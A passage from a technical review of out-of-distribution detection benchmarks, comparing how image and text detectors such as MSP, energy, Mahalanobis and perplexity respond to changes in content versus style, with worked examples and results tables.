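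NINCO corrects the labels but doesn't control for where the images come from. Only one of its 64 classes comes from ImageNet's larger collection, and most of the others come from iNaturalist, a website for nature photographs. A detector could therefore score better by detecting differences in how people took the pictures. ImageNet-OOD avoids more of these differences by drawing its images from ImageNet's larger collection, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as manually curated, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. NINCO also leaves out pictures that show known and new objects together, like the flying fox with oranges. This makes the labels clear, but such scenes are common in practice, and the test doesn't measure how a detector handles them.

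### Known classes in new styles

The designs so far mostly test whether a detector detects new content. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) also tests whether it accepts known classes that look different. The paper uses four groups of images: ordinary ID images, ID classes with a changed appearance, new classes that look fairly similar to the training data, and new classes that look very different.

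Their simplest benchmark trains a network on MNIST's handwritten digits. House numbers from SVHN and digits from USPS, another handwriting collection, count as in-distribution (ID) because they show the same ten digits. Letters from NotMNIST and clothes from FashionMNIST are the similar-looking new classes. A second uses CIFAR-10 objects, and a third trains on chest X-rays from one source and uses X-rays from other hospitals as the changed ID images.

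When only MNIST digits counted as ID, MSP had an AUROC of 89% for letters and 99% for clothes. When the restyled digits also counted as ID, these figures fell to 33% and 40%. Restyled digits make up 78% of the enlarged ID group, and the overall AUROC is a weighted average over its parts. If MNIST digits kept their scores, the AUROC for restyled digits against letters was:

(32.5% − 0.22 × 88.8%) / 0.78 ≈ 17%

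MSP ranked the restyled digit as more unusual than the letter in about five of six comparisons. In the original version of the test, a score based only on style, computed from the network's first layer, reached at least 99.8% on every unfamiliar dataset.

The restyled version has a weakness of its own. Most of its ID images now have an unusual style, while the letters and clothes look like MNIST, so a detector could gain by treating an unusual style as a sign of a known class. The score that Yang and colleagues propose, called SEM, could benefit from this:

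SEM = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here x stands for the network's final features and xₙ for the style statistics from its first layer, and a high SEM means the image is familiar. Subtracting log p(xₙ) is meant to cancel the effect of style, as the background model was in likelihood ratios, but it also raises the score of any image with a rare style. SEM reached 97% for letters in the restyled test. In the original test, where all the ID digits looked like MNIST, it reached only 77% for textures, compared with 99% for MSP.

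To prevent this, a test needs both known and new classes in the old style and in each new style. In the digits benchmark, this would mean adding letters photographed on house fronts, so that a detector couldn't use style to tell whether an image shows a digit.

### Generating the test images

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues generate test images from the training set instead of collecting photographs. They distinguish perceptual similarity (whether two images look alike) from semantic similarity (whether they show the same kind of thing). "Near" OOD images look like the training data but show a different kind of thing, while "shifted" images show the same kind of thing but look different.

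To generate either kind, they need a number for each type of similarity. For looks, they compare the activations that two images produce in several layers of a pre-trained network. For meaning, they train several classifiers and measure how much they disagree about an image:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is again entropy. Suppose that, for the same image, one classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1 and another gives "dog" a probability of 1. Their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of one bit. Each separate prediction has zero entropy, so the disagreement is one bit. If both classifiers instead give cat and dog equal probability, the disagreement is zero.

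A generative adversarial network then learns to produce near images, which resemble the training data but cause high disagreement. Mukhoti and colleagues discard images whose disagreement is above an upper limit or below a lower one, since those below the lower limit may show a known class. To make shifted images, another network alters training images so that they look different but disagreement stays low.

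With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, MSP had an AUROC of 76% on the generated near images, compared with 82% on ImageNet-O, 90% on Textures and 91% on OpenImage-O. Of the collections tested, only Species was harder, at 60%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than half of the Species images they examined show known classes. Detectors that did better on the generated images also tended to do better on photographs. Mukhoti and colleagues take this as evidence that developers may not need a separate OOD dataset.

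Disagreement between classifiers is a poor measure of whether meaning has changed, however, because the classifiers may all agree that a fox is a dog. The method then treats the fox as familiar, although such confident mistakes are the most important ones to include in a test for new content. The near images also don't show new kinds of object. Mukhoti and colleagues describe them as patches of the original classes in an odd order, which makes them unrecognisable. The test therefore measures whether a detector notices scrambled objects, which is useful, but not whether it notices new kinds of object.

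### What should a detector flag?

Researchers also disagree about which images a detector should flag, so the same output can be an error in one test and a success in another. Ahmed and Courville want alarms only for changes in content. They argue that a classifier should cope with differences in cameras and image compression, and that a detector is wrong to flag them. Vaze and colleagues likewise separate new content from low-level changes and from a model's uncertainty about its answer.

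Guerin, Delmas and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should instead catch wrong predictions, whatever causes them. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already proposed MSP for finding misclassified images as well as unfamiliar ones. Others want a detector to reveal a broken camera. Suppose a classifier has learned cats and dogs:

| Input and the classifier's answer | New content? | Wrong prediction? | Sensor fault? |
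|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a fox, "dog" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear photograph of a dog, "cat" | No | Yes | No |
| Noisy photograph of a dog from a faulty camera, "dog" | No | No | Yes |
| The same noisy photograph, "cat" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Black frame from a dead camera, "cat" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three aims agree only about the black frame. It counts as new content here because it shows no known class.

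#### Testing for new content

For the first aim, a test set needs known and new classes from the same source, both in several styles, with every image checked for known objects. A leave-one-out test on a cleaned dataset, with altered copies of both the known and the held-out classes, would come close. In every style, the detector should flag the new classes and accept the known ones.

#### Testing for wrong predictions

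Guerin and colleagues report that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety and don't show which monitor catches errors best. Suppose a classifier labels every image as a cat or a dog. In a test, it mislabels 45 of 900 cats and dogs, and all 100 foxes. A detector that flags every fox and nothing else has an AUROC of 100% for detecting new content, but it misses 45 of the classifier's 145 errors.

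A test for this aim needs ordinary images, changed images and new classes in realistic proportions, along with the classifier's answer to each. Whether a monitor should flag an image depends on that answer, so retraining the classifier changes the test. Monitors are easiest to compare on one fixed classifier, because a better classifier makes fewer errors and the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

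This aim also changes how we should judge MSP on restyled digits. The full-spectrum test counts low confidence on a house number as a detector error. But if a network trained on MNIST misreads the number, low confidence is the right output for a safety monitor.

#### Testing for sensor faults

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that feature-based detectors can detect subtle changes in content well yet miss noise from a faulty sensor and simple images such as handwritten digits. Training concentrates most of the variation in a network's features along the few directions that separate the classes. Those directions dominate the distance between two feature vectors, so a change in the remaining directions barely affects that distance.

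Their detector, D-KNN, measures one nearest-neighbour distance in the main directions and another in the remaining ones. It converts each distance into standard deviations from the ID average, then averages the two results. As with the Mahalanobis score, a small change counts for more where familiar images vary little.

For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, the share of MNIST digits missed (FPR95) depended heavily on the network:

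| Network | Energy | Nearest neighbour | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.01% | 31% | 2% |
| ResNet-18 | 19% | 84% | 55% |
| DenseNet-101 | 63% | 2% | 6% |

In the first network, D-KNN greatly improved on the ordinary nearest-neighbour score, but the energy score already caught nearly every digit. In DenseNet-101, the ordinary nearest-neighbour score was better than D-KNN. Detectors do therefore miss simple images, but whether this happens depends on both the detector and the network.

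D-KNN detects sensor noise only slightly better than the ordinary nearest-neighbour score does. On Gaussian noise, its AUROC was 94.9%, compared with 93.4% for the ordinary score. Peng and colleagues report a larger gain, from 79.7% to 94.9%, because they compare D-KNN with MSP. Over seven kinds of corruption, the averages were 87.7% for D-KNN and 86.4% for the ordinary score.

This experiment counts noisy CIFAR-100 images as OOD even though they show known classes, whereas the full-spectrum benchmark for CIFAR-10 counts corrupted images of known classes as ID. A detector that flags all such images would therefore be perfect on the first test and do badly on the second.

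Bitterwolf and colleagues include a simpler check for camera failures, using 17 sets of artificial images such as plain black, white or grey frames. They suggest counting a detector as failing if it misses more than 10% of any set, and reporting these failures separately from the average on photographs. The Mahalanobis score was part of the best detector on NINCO, but it failed several of these checks on at least 21 of 26 networks. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, it missed every black, white and grey frame, while MSP missed none.

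A fuller test for sensor faults would use images of the same scenes from a working camera and from cameras with increasingly severe faults. This holds the content fixed and changes the image quality, the reverse of a test for new content. The test should also include clear images of new objects, such as a fox, taken with the working camera, to check that the detector doesn't mistake new content for a sensor fault.

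## Do classifier-based detectors respond more to new content or to new style?

Two controlled studies of ImageNet classifiers seem to give opposite answers, but they measure different things, so their results can both be true. Yang and colleagues, who built the ImageNet-OOD test set, conclude that modern detectors respond more to changes in style than to changes in content. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, find that content has the larger effect on most detectors.

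### Choosing the classes for ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues took their new classes from ImageNet-21K. Its photographs were collected the same way as ImageNet's, so they should differ little in style. The difficult part was finding classes that don't overlap with the known ones.

They first removed the known classes and everything above or below them in WordNet. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream, a known class. They also removed the classes under "organism", where WordNet's links are unreliable. "Herbivore", for example, contains pictures of cattle, which belong to a known class, but WordNet doesn't connect the two. This left 5,074 candidate classes.

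Yang and colleagues compared each known class only with its siblings in WordNet, such as a microwave with a coffee maker. This took 13,831 comparisons, whereas comparing every candidate with every known class would have taken about five million. They looked at example images and kept 1,000 classes that a person could tell apart from the known ones. They excluded violas, for example, because a viola looks almost the same as a violin.

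They then applied two more filters. To avoid the problem of the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles, they broadened each known class as far up WordNet as possible without including another known class, and dropped any new class that fell inside the broadened one. They then inspected the 1,000 images most similar to ImageNet's own. At this stage they removed "aqualung", because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. After these filters, 637 classes remained.

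Most classes in ImageNet-OOD are tools, buildings, clothes and dishes. Some are people or plants, such as nurse and blueberry, which the "organism" rule should have excluded, but almost none are animals. The dataset is a good test for new objects, but it doesn't show whether a detector can find a new species.

### New objects against restyled known ones

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. Three of the detectors have not appeared earlier in this report. ReAct caps unusually large features before computing the energy, ASH-B discards most of the features, and Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and the classifier's weights for each class.

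The known classes appeared either as ordinary ImageNet photographs or in one of three altered forms. ImageNet-C contains photographs corrupted by, for example, blur or noise. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 known classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches. The new classes always came from ImageNet-OOD.

| AUROC for new classes | Known classes in ordinary photographs | Known classes, corrupted | Known classes as art or toys | Known classes as sketches |
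|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

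With ordinary photographs, the best detector beats MSP by only 0.9 points. With art or sketches, all nine detectors have an AUROC below 50%, so they usually rate an artwork or sketch of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of a new one. MSP has the highest AUROC in all three altered columns, so the newer detectors are more easily misled by style.

The newer detectors had looked better than MSP on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from outside ImageNet. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit's gain over MSP fell from 3.3 points to 0.7, ViM's from 4.3 to 0, and ASH-B's from 5.5 to −0.3. Yang and colleagues examined the images on which the detectors disagreed most and found that ViM tends to flag pictures that look like textures, and ASH-B pictures that contain text. They conclude that such differences in style had inflated the earlier results. The two test sets also show different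 objects, though, so style may not explain the whole change.

#### Matching the size of the change

A sketch of a dog may simply differ more from a photograph of a dog than one kitchen tool differs from another. To compare changes of similar size, Yang and colleagues measured how far each image lies from its closest ImageNet photograph, using features from a network that had learned from other photographs without labels. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, so that the images in a group had similar distances. For each group, they measured how well a detector separated it from ordinary ImageNet photographs. They then fitted a line to each collection:

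AUROC = α + β × distance

For energy, the 95% confidence interval for α was 85.0% to 87.4% with ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% with ImageNet-OOD. The two intervals also didn't overlap for ViM and ReAct, but they did for MSP. So when the images were at a similar distance from the training photographs, the three newer detectors (energy, ViM and ReAct) reacted more strongly to a known class in a new style than to a new class in a familiar style.

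This is better evidence than the main table, but α is the AUROC that each line predicts at a distance of zero. The gap is the same at other distances only if the two lines have the same slope. A different network might also measure the sizes of the changes differently.

#### Alarms on correctly classified images

An alarm on a sketch is useful if the classifier would misclassify the sketch. Yang and colleagues therefore counted alarms on images that the classifier got right, with the threshold set to flag 75% of the new objects. MSP flagged 18% of the correctly classified ordinary photographs, 42% of the art and toys, and 54% of the corrupted photographs. The figures were 19%, 61% and 67% for energy, and 58%, 83% and 92% for the nearest-neighbour score. Many of the alarms about style are therefore unnecessary, even for safety.

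Art and toys change more than style, since a toy dog also differs in shape from a real one. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, kept the picture itself the same. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed them again with different lighting and camera settings, producing 202,000 images. MSP, ODIN and ViM scored these images across the whole range from familiar to new. Some settings destroyed details that a classifier needs, so it was appropriate to score some of the images as new.

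#### Detecting wrong predictions

MSP was also the best of the nine detectors at catching wrong predictions in all five comparisons. Guerin and colleagues recommend this aim for safety monitors. With ordinary photographs and ImageNet-OOD, MSP's AUROC was 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the maximum logit. This seems odd, because the maximum logit was slightly better at detecting new classes, and every prediction on a new class is wrong.

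The explanation lies in the known images that the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier is right on 76% of known images, as a standard ResNet-50 is, the AUROC for new classes is a weighted average:

AUROC = 0.76 × (AUROC against correctly classified images) + 0.24 × (AUROC against misclassified images)

MSP: 0.76 × 86.9% + 0.24 × 54.7% = 79.2%

maximum logit: 0.76 × 86.3% + 0.24 × 61.8% = 80.4%

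The maximum logit is slightly worse at distinguishing new objects from correctly classified images. Its whole advantage comes from scoring misclassified images of known classes as more familiar. This improves its results in a test for new classes but makes it a worse safety monitor.

### A grid of content and style

Long and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between known and new content. For example, ImageNet has the class "African elephant", and ImageNet-21K has the class "African bush elephant", a species of African elephant. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which nobody can say how many grains of sand must be removed before a heap stops being a heap. Their benchmark, IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD), therefore measures separately how much each image differs from ImageNet in content and in style.

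#### Splitting CLIP's features

Long and colleagues take a feature vector f from CLIP, multiply it by a matrix W and cut the result in half:

content features = first half of fW

style features = second half of fW

A penalty during training keeps W close to a pure rotation, so that the multiplication itself loses no information. They trained W on text, because it is easy to change one part of a phrase at a time. Take "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a car". In the content half, the two dog phrases should be closer together than the two photo phrases, so training reduces

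distance(photo of a dog, sketch of a dog) − distance(photo of a dog, photo of a car) + margin

In the style half, the order of the two distances is reversed. CLIP gives images and captions comparable features, so the same W can also split an image's features.

Long and colleagues checked the split by classifying ImageNet photographs with the full features and with each half. Accuracy was 70.1% with the full features, 67.5% with the content half and 7.3% with the style half. On ImageNet-R, the content half did slightly better than the full features (66.8% against 64.8%), which suggests that it depends less on style. The style half still carries some information about content, however, since guessing among 1,000 classes would give an accuracy of only 0.1%.

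#### Measuring sensitivity

An image's content distance is the distance from its content features to those of its tenth-closest ImageNet photograph, and its style distance is the same measure for style features. Long and colleagues divided each distance into eight levels, sorting 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into a grid of 64 groups. They used each group in turn as the OOD data, with ImageNet test photographs as the ID data and a ResNet-50 as the classifier.

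For each content level i, they averaged a detector's AUROC over the style levels to get xᵢ. The sensitivity to content is:

sensitivity = | Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(i − 4.5) / Σᵢ (i − 4.5)² |

Here x̄ is the average of the eight values and 4.5 is the middle of the levels 1 to 8. The formula gives the slope of the best-fitting line, in points of AUROC per level. If AUROC rose steadily from 50% at level 1 to 85% at level 8, the sensitivity would be 5. Averaging over content levels instead gives the sensitivity to style. Long and colleagues consider a detector good if its sensitivity is high for content and low for style.

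The absolute value doesn't show whether detection improves or gets worse, so the table includes the sign, taken from the correlations that Long and colleagues also report. The last two columns are based on a second set of images, which Long and colleagues generated. DICE keeps only the classifier weights that contribute most, GradNorm uses the classifier's gradients, and RankFeat removes the strongest component of the features.

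| Change in AUROC per level | ImageNet-21K, content | ImageNet-21K, style | Generated images, content | Generated images, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +3.52 | +0.75 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 | +2.96 | −0.13 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
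| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

On ImageNet-21K, the slope for MSP implies that it gains about 39 points from the lowest to the highest content level and loses about 14 points from the lowest to the highest style level. New objects were therefore harder to detect in an unusual style. Long and colleagues suggest that the style makes it harder for the classifier to extract the content.

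The true effect of style may be even more negative. Content and style distances tend to rise together, so some groups have few or no images. The group with the lowest content and style levels has 472,201 images, but no image combines the lowest content level with the highest style level. Long and colleagues left out groups with too few images. The averages at high style levels therefore come mostly from images with very new content, which are easier to detect.

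RankFeat appears to respond equally to content and style, but only weakly to both. Its AUROC on all of ImageNet-21K was only 57%. When Long and colleagues measured the share of missed images (FPR95) instead of AUROC, its sensitivity was 1.52 for content and 0.06 for style. GradNorm reached an overall AUROC of 70% despite its low sensitivity to content. Long and colleagues suspect that it uses low-level features that CLIP doesn't extract.

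#### Stronger styles

ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style, so Long and colleagues generated 320,000 images in 51 styles, including film noir, stained glass and papercut. A stronger style now made detection easier for five of the eight detectors, and for the Mahalanobis detector, style had a slightly larger effect than content.

The levels in the table come from the wording of the prompt, so they don't measure how closely the generated image followed it. Long and colleagues also point out that detectors can recognise generated images by their artefacts, which raises AUROC even where the content has hardly changed, flattening the slope for content. The two halves of the table also measure distance differently, so only the signs and the order of the detectors can be compared between them.

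### Why the conclusions differ

Yang and colleagues treat known objects in a new style as familiar images that a detector should accept. In IS-OOD, the familiar images are always ordinary photographs, and every image from the grid counts as OOD. Suppose that a classifier knows cats but not foxes, and that a detector gives these scores:

| | Photograph | Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat (known)** | 2 | 6 |
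| **Fox (new)** | 5 | 5 |

Yang and colleagues would compare the sketch of the cat (6) with the photograph of the fox (5) and find that the detector ranks them the wrong way round. Long and colleagues would compare each picture of the fox (5) with the photograph of the cat (2) and find that style makes no difference. Both findings would be right, but the IS-OOD test has no counterpart to the sketch of the cat, which causes the false alarm. Low sensitivity to style on that test therefore doesn't show that a detector will accept known objects in a new style.

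Scores like these are plausible if detectors respond mainly to missing features, as Dietterich and Guyer propose. A sketch of a cat lacks the fur and colour that the classifier relies on, whereas a fox had fewer familiar features to lose. Neither study tested this explanation.

The range of styles also differs. Yang and colleagues used sketches, toys and corrupted photographs, while most ImageNet-21K images are photographs much like those in ImageNet. When Long and colleagues introduced stronger styles, several detectors began to flag images because of their style, a result closer to that of Yang and colleagues.

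The sizes of the two sensitivities aren't comparable either. Levels of content and style are both intervals of CLIP distance, but they need not be equal amounts of change. If Long and colleagues had divided the same range of styles into four levels instead of eight, the slope for style would have roughly doubled without any change in the detector. The figures of 5.59 and 1.95 therefore don't show that MSP is three times as sensitive to content as to style, and it is safer to compare the detectors within one column.

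The content levels also depend on what CLIP treats as content. Long and colleagues, for example, count beaches and snow as content, though other benchmarks treat them as background. Images at the lowest level may actually show a known class, such as the African bush elephant, in which case a detector is right to accept them. Doubtful labels at the bottom of the scale therefore account for part of the steep rise with content.

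The results also conflict for particular detectors. The nearest-neighbour score was the most sensitive to content in IS-OOD, with an AUROC of 79% on images with larger changes of content, but it came last on ImageNet-OOD, with 59%. Style can't explain this gap, because both tests use ordinary ImageNet photographs as the familiar images. The choice of networks, new classes or detector settings must matter too.

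Most of these detectors respond to new content when the style stays close to the training photographs, but a strong change of style can make a known object score as more unusual than a new one. The two studies' results together support this conclusion, which is more limited than either study's headline.

### Do newer models follow the same pattern?

CLIP-based detectors also have trouble with known objects that look different. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that most detectors got noticeably worse when only the images of known classes were replaced with images from ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered scenes, partly hidden or from extreme viewpoints.

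*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) splits ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 new ones, with closely related classes on opposite sides. For example, the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees is new. It then adds art, corrupted photographs and ImageNet-V2 images of both known and new classes, so a detector can't use style alone to tell whether a class is known.

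All nine CLIP-based detectors lost between 4 and 7 points of AUROC. Their scores fell from 67–81% to 62–75%, and their ranking hardly changed. The AUROC pools all styles, so it doesn't show whether the detectors flagged known classes in new styles or became worse at telling classes apart within each style.

Noda and colleagues also conclude that tuning CLIP on a few example images ties a detector to the style of those images, but their evidence is weak. The four tuned detectors lost 5.9 points on average, the other five lost 5.3, and CLIPN, one of those five, lost the most. Tuning more clearly hurt detection on wildlife-camera photographs, some of them taken at new locations. A tuning method called CoOp raised CLIP's accuracy on known animals from 8% to 41% but lowered the AUROC for new animals from 76% to 71%.

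Even when a detector responds to both kinds of change, its score alone gives an engineer little help in deciding whether an alarm is about content or style, though several measurements together can help more. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to identify the kind of change from a detector's score. For CIFAR-10, the five kinds were butterflies, handwritten digits, flipped images, blacked-out pixels and tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. The network was right 32% to 53% of the time with one detector's score and 71% with the scores of ten detectors together. For ImageNet, it was right 17% to 23% of the time with one score and 34% with all ten. A new method that measures how well a diffusion model restores an image at many noise levels reached 62% on ImageNet.

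#### New content inside ImageNet

Newer networks do much better on ImageNet-OOD. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, report that EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, reaches an AUROC of 96.2% with the best of 21 detectors. But EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K labels, so its training may have included many of the supposedly new classes.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then looked for new content inside ImageNet's own validation set, where differences in source can't help a detector. An earlier relabelling project could not assign 2,597 of the 50,000 images to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined these images using an AI model's descriptions, reverse image search and pictures of similar known classes. They kept 655 images whose content they could identify and which showed no known class. One of these shows a fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had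 labelled "electric ray".

At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, EVA02-L with its best detector missed 65% of these images, compared with 19% of ImageNet-OOD. The controlled source is probably not the only reason for the difference, because people had already mistaken these images for known classes, and 55% of them show a class closely related to the original label. The result shows that detectors still miss subtle changes in content when style doesn't help distinguish the images, but it doesn't show how much of their success elsewhere comes from style.

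The idea of a new class is doubtful for vision-language models. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that models trained on open-ended image descriptions have no fixed list of known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fixing the list of known names and adding a second list of outside names. When a language model suggested close relatives of each known class for the second list, the best vision-language model, SigLIP2, missed 51% of the 655 images. When the second list included the correct names of the new objects, it missed 6%. SigLIP2's features therefore distinguish most of the new content, but the detector can use the difference only if someone supplies the right names.

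## Do language-model scores track what a text means?

Text detectors can make the same two errors as image detectors. They can miss new content when a single changed word reverses a sentence's meaning, and they can react to new wording when a complete rewrite leaves the meaning unchanged. Most text detectors use a classifier's confidence, distances between learned features, or the probability that a language model assigns to the text.

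### Perplexity

A language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Perplexity turns these predictions into an OOD score:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ given the earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A higher perplexity means a more surprising text.

Suppose a language model is trained on past requests to an assistant that handles only flight bookings. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

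| Request | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "please book me a flight" | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 2.2 |
| "please book me a taxi" | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.01 | 4.8 |
| "a flight book me please" | 0.05, 0.2, 0.01, 0.5, 0.05 | 13.2 |

The taxi request has new content, but its familiar phrasing makes it less surprising than an oddly worded request for a flight. Any threshold that flags the taxi request also flags the flight request in the last row.

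New content is harder to detect in long texts because perplexity averages over all the words. Replacing "flight" with "taxi", which is 50 times less likely here, multiplies the perplexity of a five-word request by 50^(1/5) ≈ 2.2, but that of a 50-word message by only 50^(1/50) ≈ 1.08.

### New topics and new styles

Arora, Huang and He compared perplexity with MSP on 14 pairs of datasets in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021). Much as Ren and colleagues had done for likelihood ratios, they split a text into semantic features, which help predict its label, and background features, which don't. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic because it suggests a positive opinion, while "movie" is background. Book reviews have a different background but express opinions in similar words.

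If the two parts are independent and the background is equally common under every label, it cancels out of an ideal classifier's prediction:

p(y given x) ∝ p(x_S given y) p(x_B given y) p(y) ∝ p(x_S given y) p(y)

Here x_S is the semantic part of text x, x_B is its background, and y is the label. A change in x_B can't affect the classifier's confidence. The probability of the whole text depends on both parts, so a change in either can affect it.

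A large number of background features also obscures changes in a text's content, just as irrelevant features do for image detectors. When Arora and colleagues simulated texts with 40 semantic and 160 background features, confidence scores detected semantic shifts better than density scores did, but were worse at detecting background shifts.

For real text, they trained a RoBERTa classifier for MSP and a GPT-2 language model of similar size for perplexity. The table shows six of the 14 pairs.

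| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity, AUROC | MSP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Wikipedia texts in four classes | Wikipedia texts in ten other classes | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Film reviews from SST-2 | Film reviews from IMDB | 97.9% | 66.2% |
| Film reviews from SST-2 | Business reviews from Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| Sentence pairs from SNLI | Sentence pairs from MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% |
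| Sentence pairs from MNLI | Sentence pairs from RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% |

MSP had a higher AUROC than perplexity on both semantic-shift pairs (the first two rows), with an average of 84% against 68%. Perplexity had the higher AUROC on 11 of the 12 background-shift pairs, with an average of 88% against 67%. The background-shift result is much better supported because it rests on 12 pairs rather than two.

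The two collections of film reviews share a subject and the same two labels, positive and negative, but differ in features such as length. Perplexity separated them almost perfectly, so it can respond strongly even when the content relevant to the task stays the same.

Most of the pairs are also easy to separate by vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words, trained on labelled examples from both sides, reached an AUROC of at least 96% on every pair except the news topics. On those it reached 72%, below MSP's 79%, which suggests that MSP used more than word counts.

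MSP's weak results on background shifts aren't necessarily errors. The classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on its own test data (94.4% against 93.8%), so there was little reason to flag the reviews if the goal was to catch wrong predictions. But a classifier trained on SNLI lost 23 points of accuracy on RTE, and MSP's AUROC for that pair was only 79%.

*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) extended the comparison to newer detectors. Energy, ReAct and GradNorm beat MSP only on semantic shifts, while the nearest-neighbour score did well on both kinds of shift. Shuffling the words of unfamiliar news texts made them easier to detect, even though the vocabulary stayed the same. But shuffling destroys much of a text's meaning as well as its word order, so this experiment doesn't separate meaning from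 form either.

### Small edits and repeated phrases

Arora and colleagues also tried challenge datasets, which researchers build to expose a model's weaknesses. Most of these use MNLI's task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Challenge data | Perplexity, AUROC | MSP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews minimally edited to reverse the opinion | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| Template sentences that share words but don't follow from each other | 98.3% | 55.0% |
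| "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 44.5% | 60.5% |
| "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 42.4% | 61.7% |
| "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | 19.6% | 51.6% |
| A spelling error in the first sentence | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Second sentence made by swapping in an antonym | 4.5% | 55.3% |
| Problems that require reasoning about numbers | 27.5% | 75.8% |

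Arora and colleagues attribute MSP's failures to misleading cues. A classifier may learn to predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. It then stays confident on sentences chosen to break that rule. Perplexity detected the template sentences, presumably because of their unusual phrasing.

Perplexity also failed because a short addition hardly changes the average over a whole text, and because repetition makes a text more predictable. Suppose a model gives every word in two ten-word sentences a probability of 0.1, so their perplexity is 10. If the second sentence copies the first but replaces one word with its antonym, the nine copied words might each have a probability of 0.9. Even if the antonym has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity of the pair falls to 4.7. The antonym pairs therefore look more familiar than ordinary text, much as simple images can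 have a higher likelihood than a model's training images.

Some of these results don't show a failure to detect new content. Adding "and true is true" leaves a sentence's meaning unchanged, so a detector of changes in meaning should accept the sentence. The same applies to the test called "negation", whose added phrase doesn't negate anything. The edits to the film reviews do reverse their meaning, but a negative review still belongs to a class in the model's training data. A detector for new classes should therefore accept it, while a detector that checks whether an edit preserved the author's opinion should reject it.

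### Detectors for text generators

A summariser or chatbot has no fixed list of classes, so MSP doesn't apply directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) averages the features of a text's tokens and scores the text by the Mahalanobis distance of that average from the training texts. To find which sentences make an article unusual, it removes one sentence at a time and recomputes the score. In one news article, the sentences that raised the score were tweets with emojis, which could stand out for their style, their subject or both.

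Averaging can hide an anomaly. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give an example in which every text has two tokens. In familiar texts, the tokens have features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and in unfamiliar texts, near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Their detector, also called AP-OOD, learns which tokens to emphasise:

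weight of token s = exp(β zₛᵀw) / Σₜ exp(β zₜᵀw)

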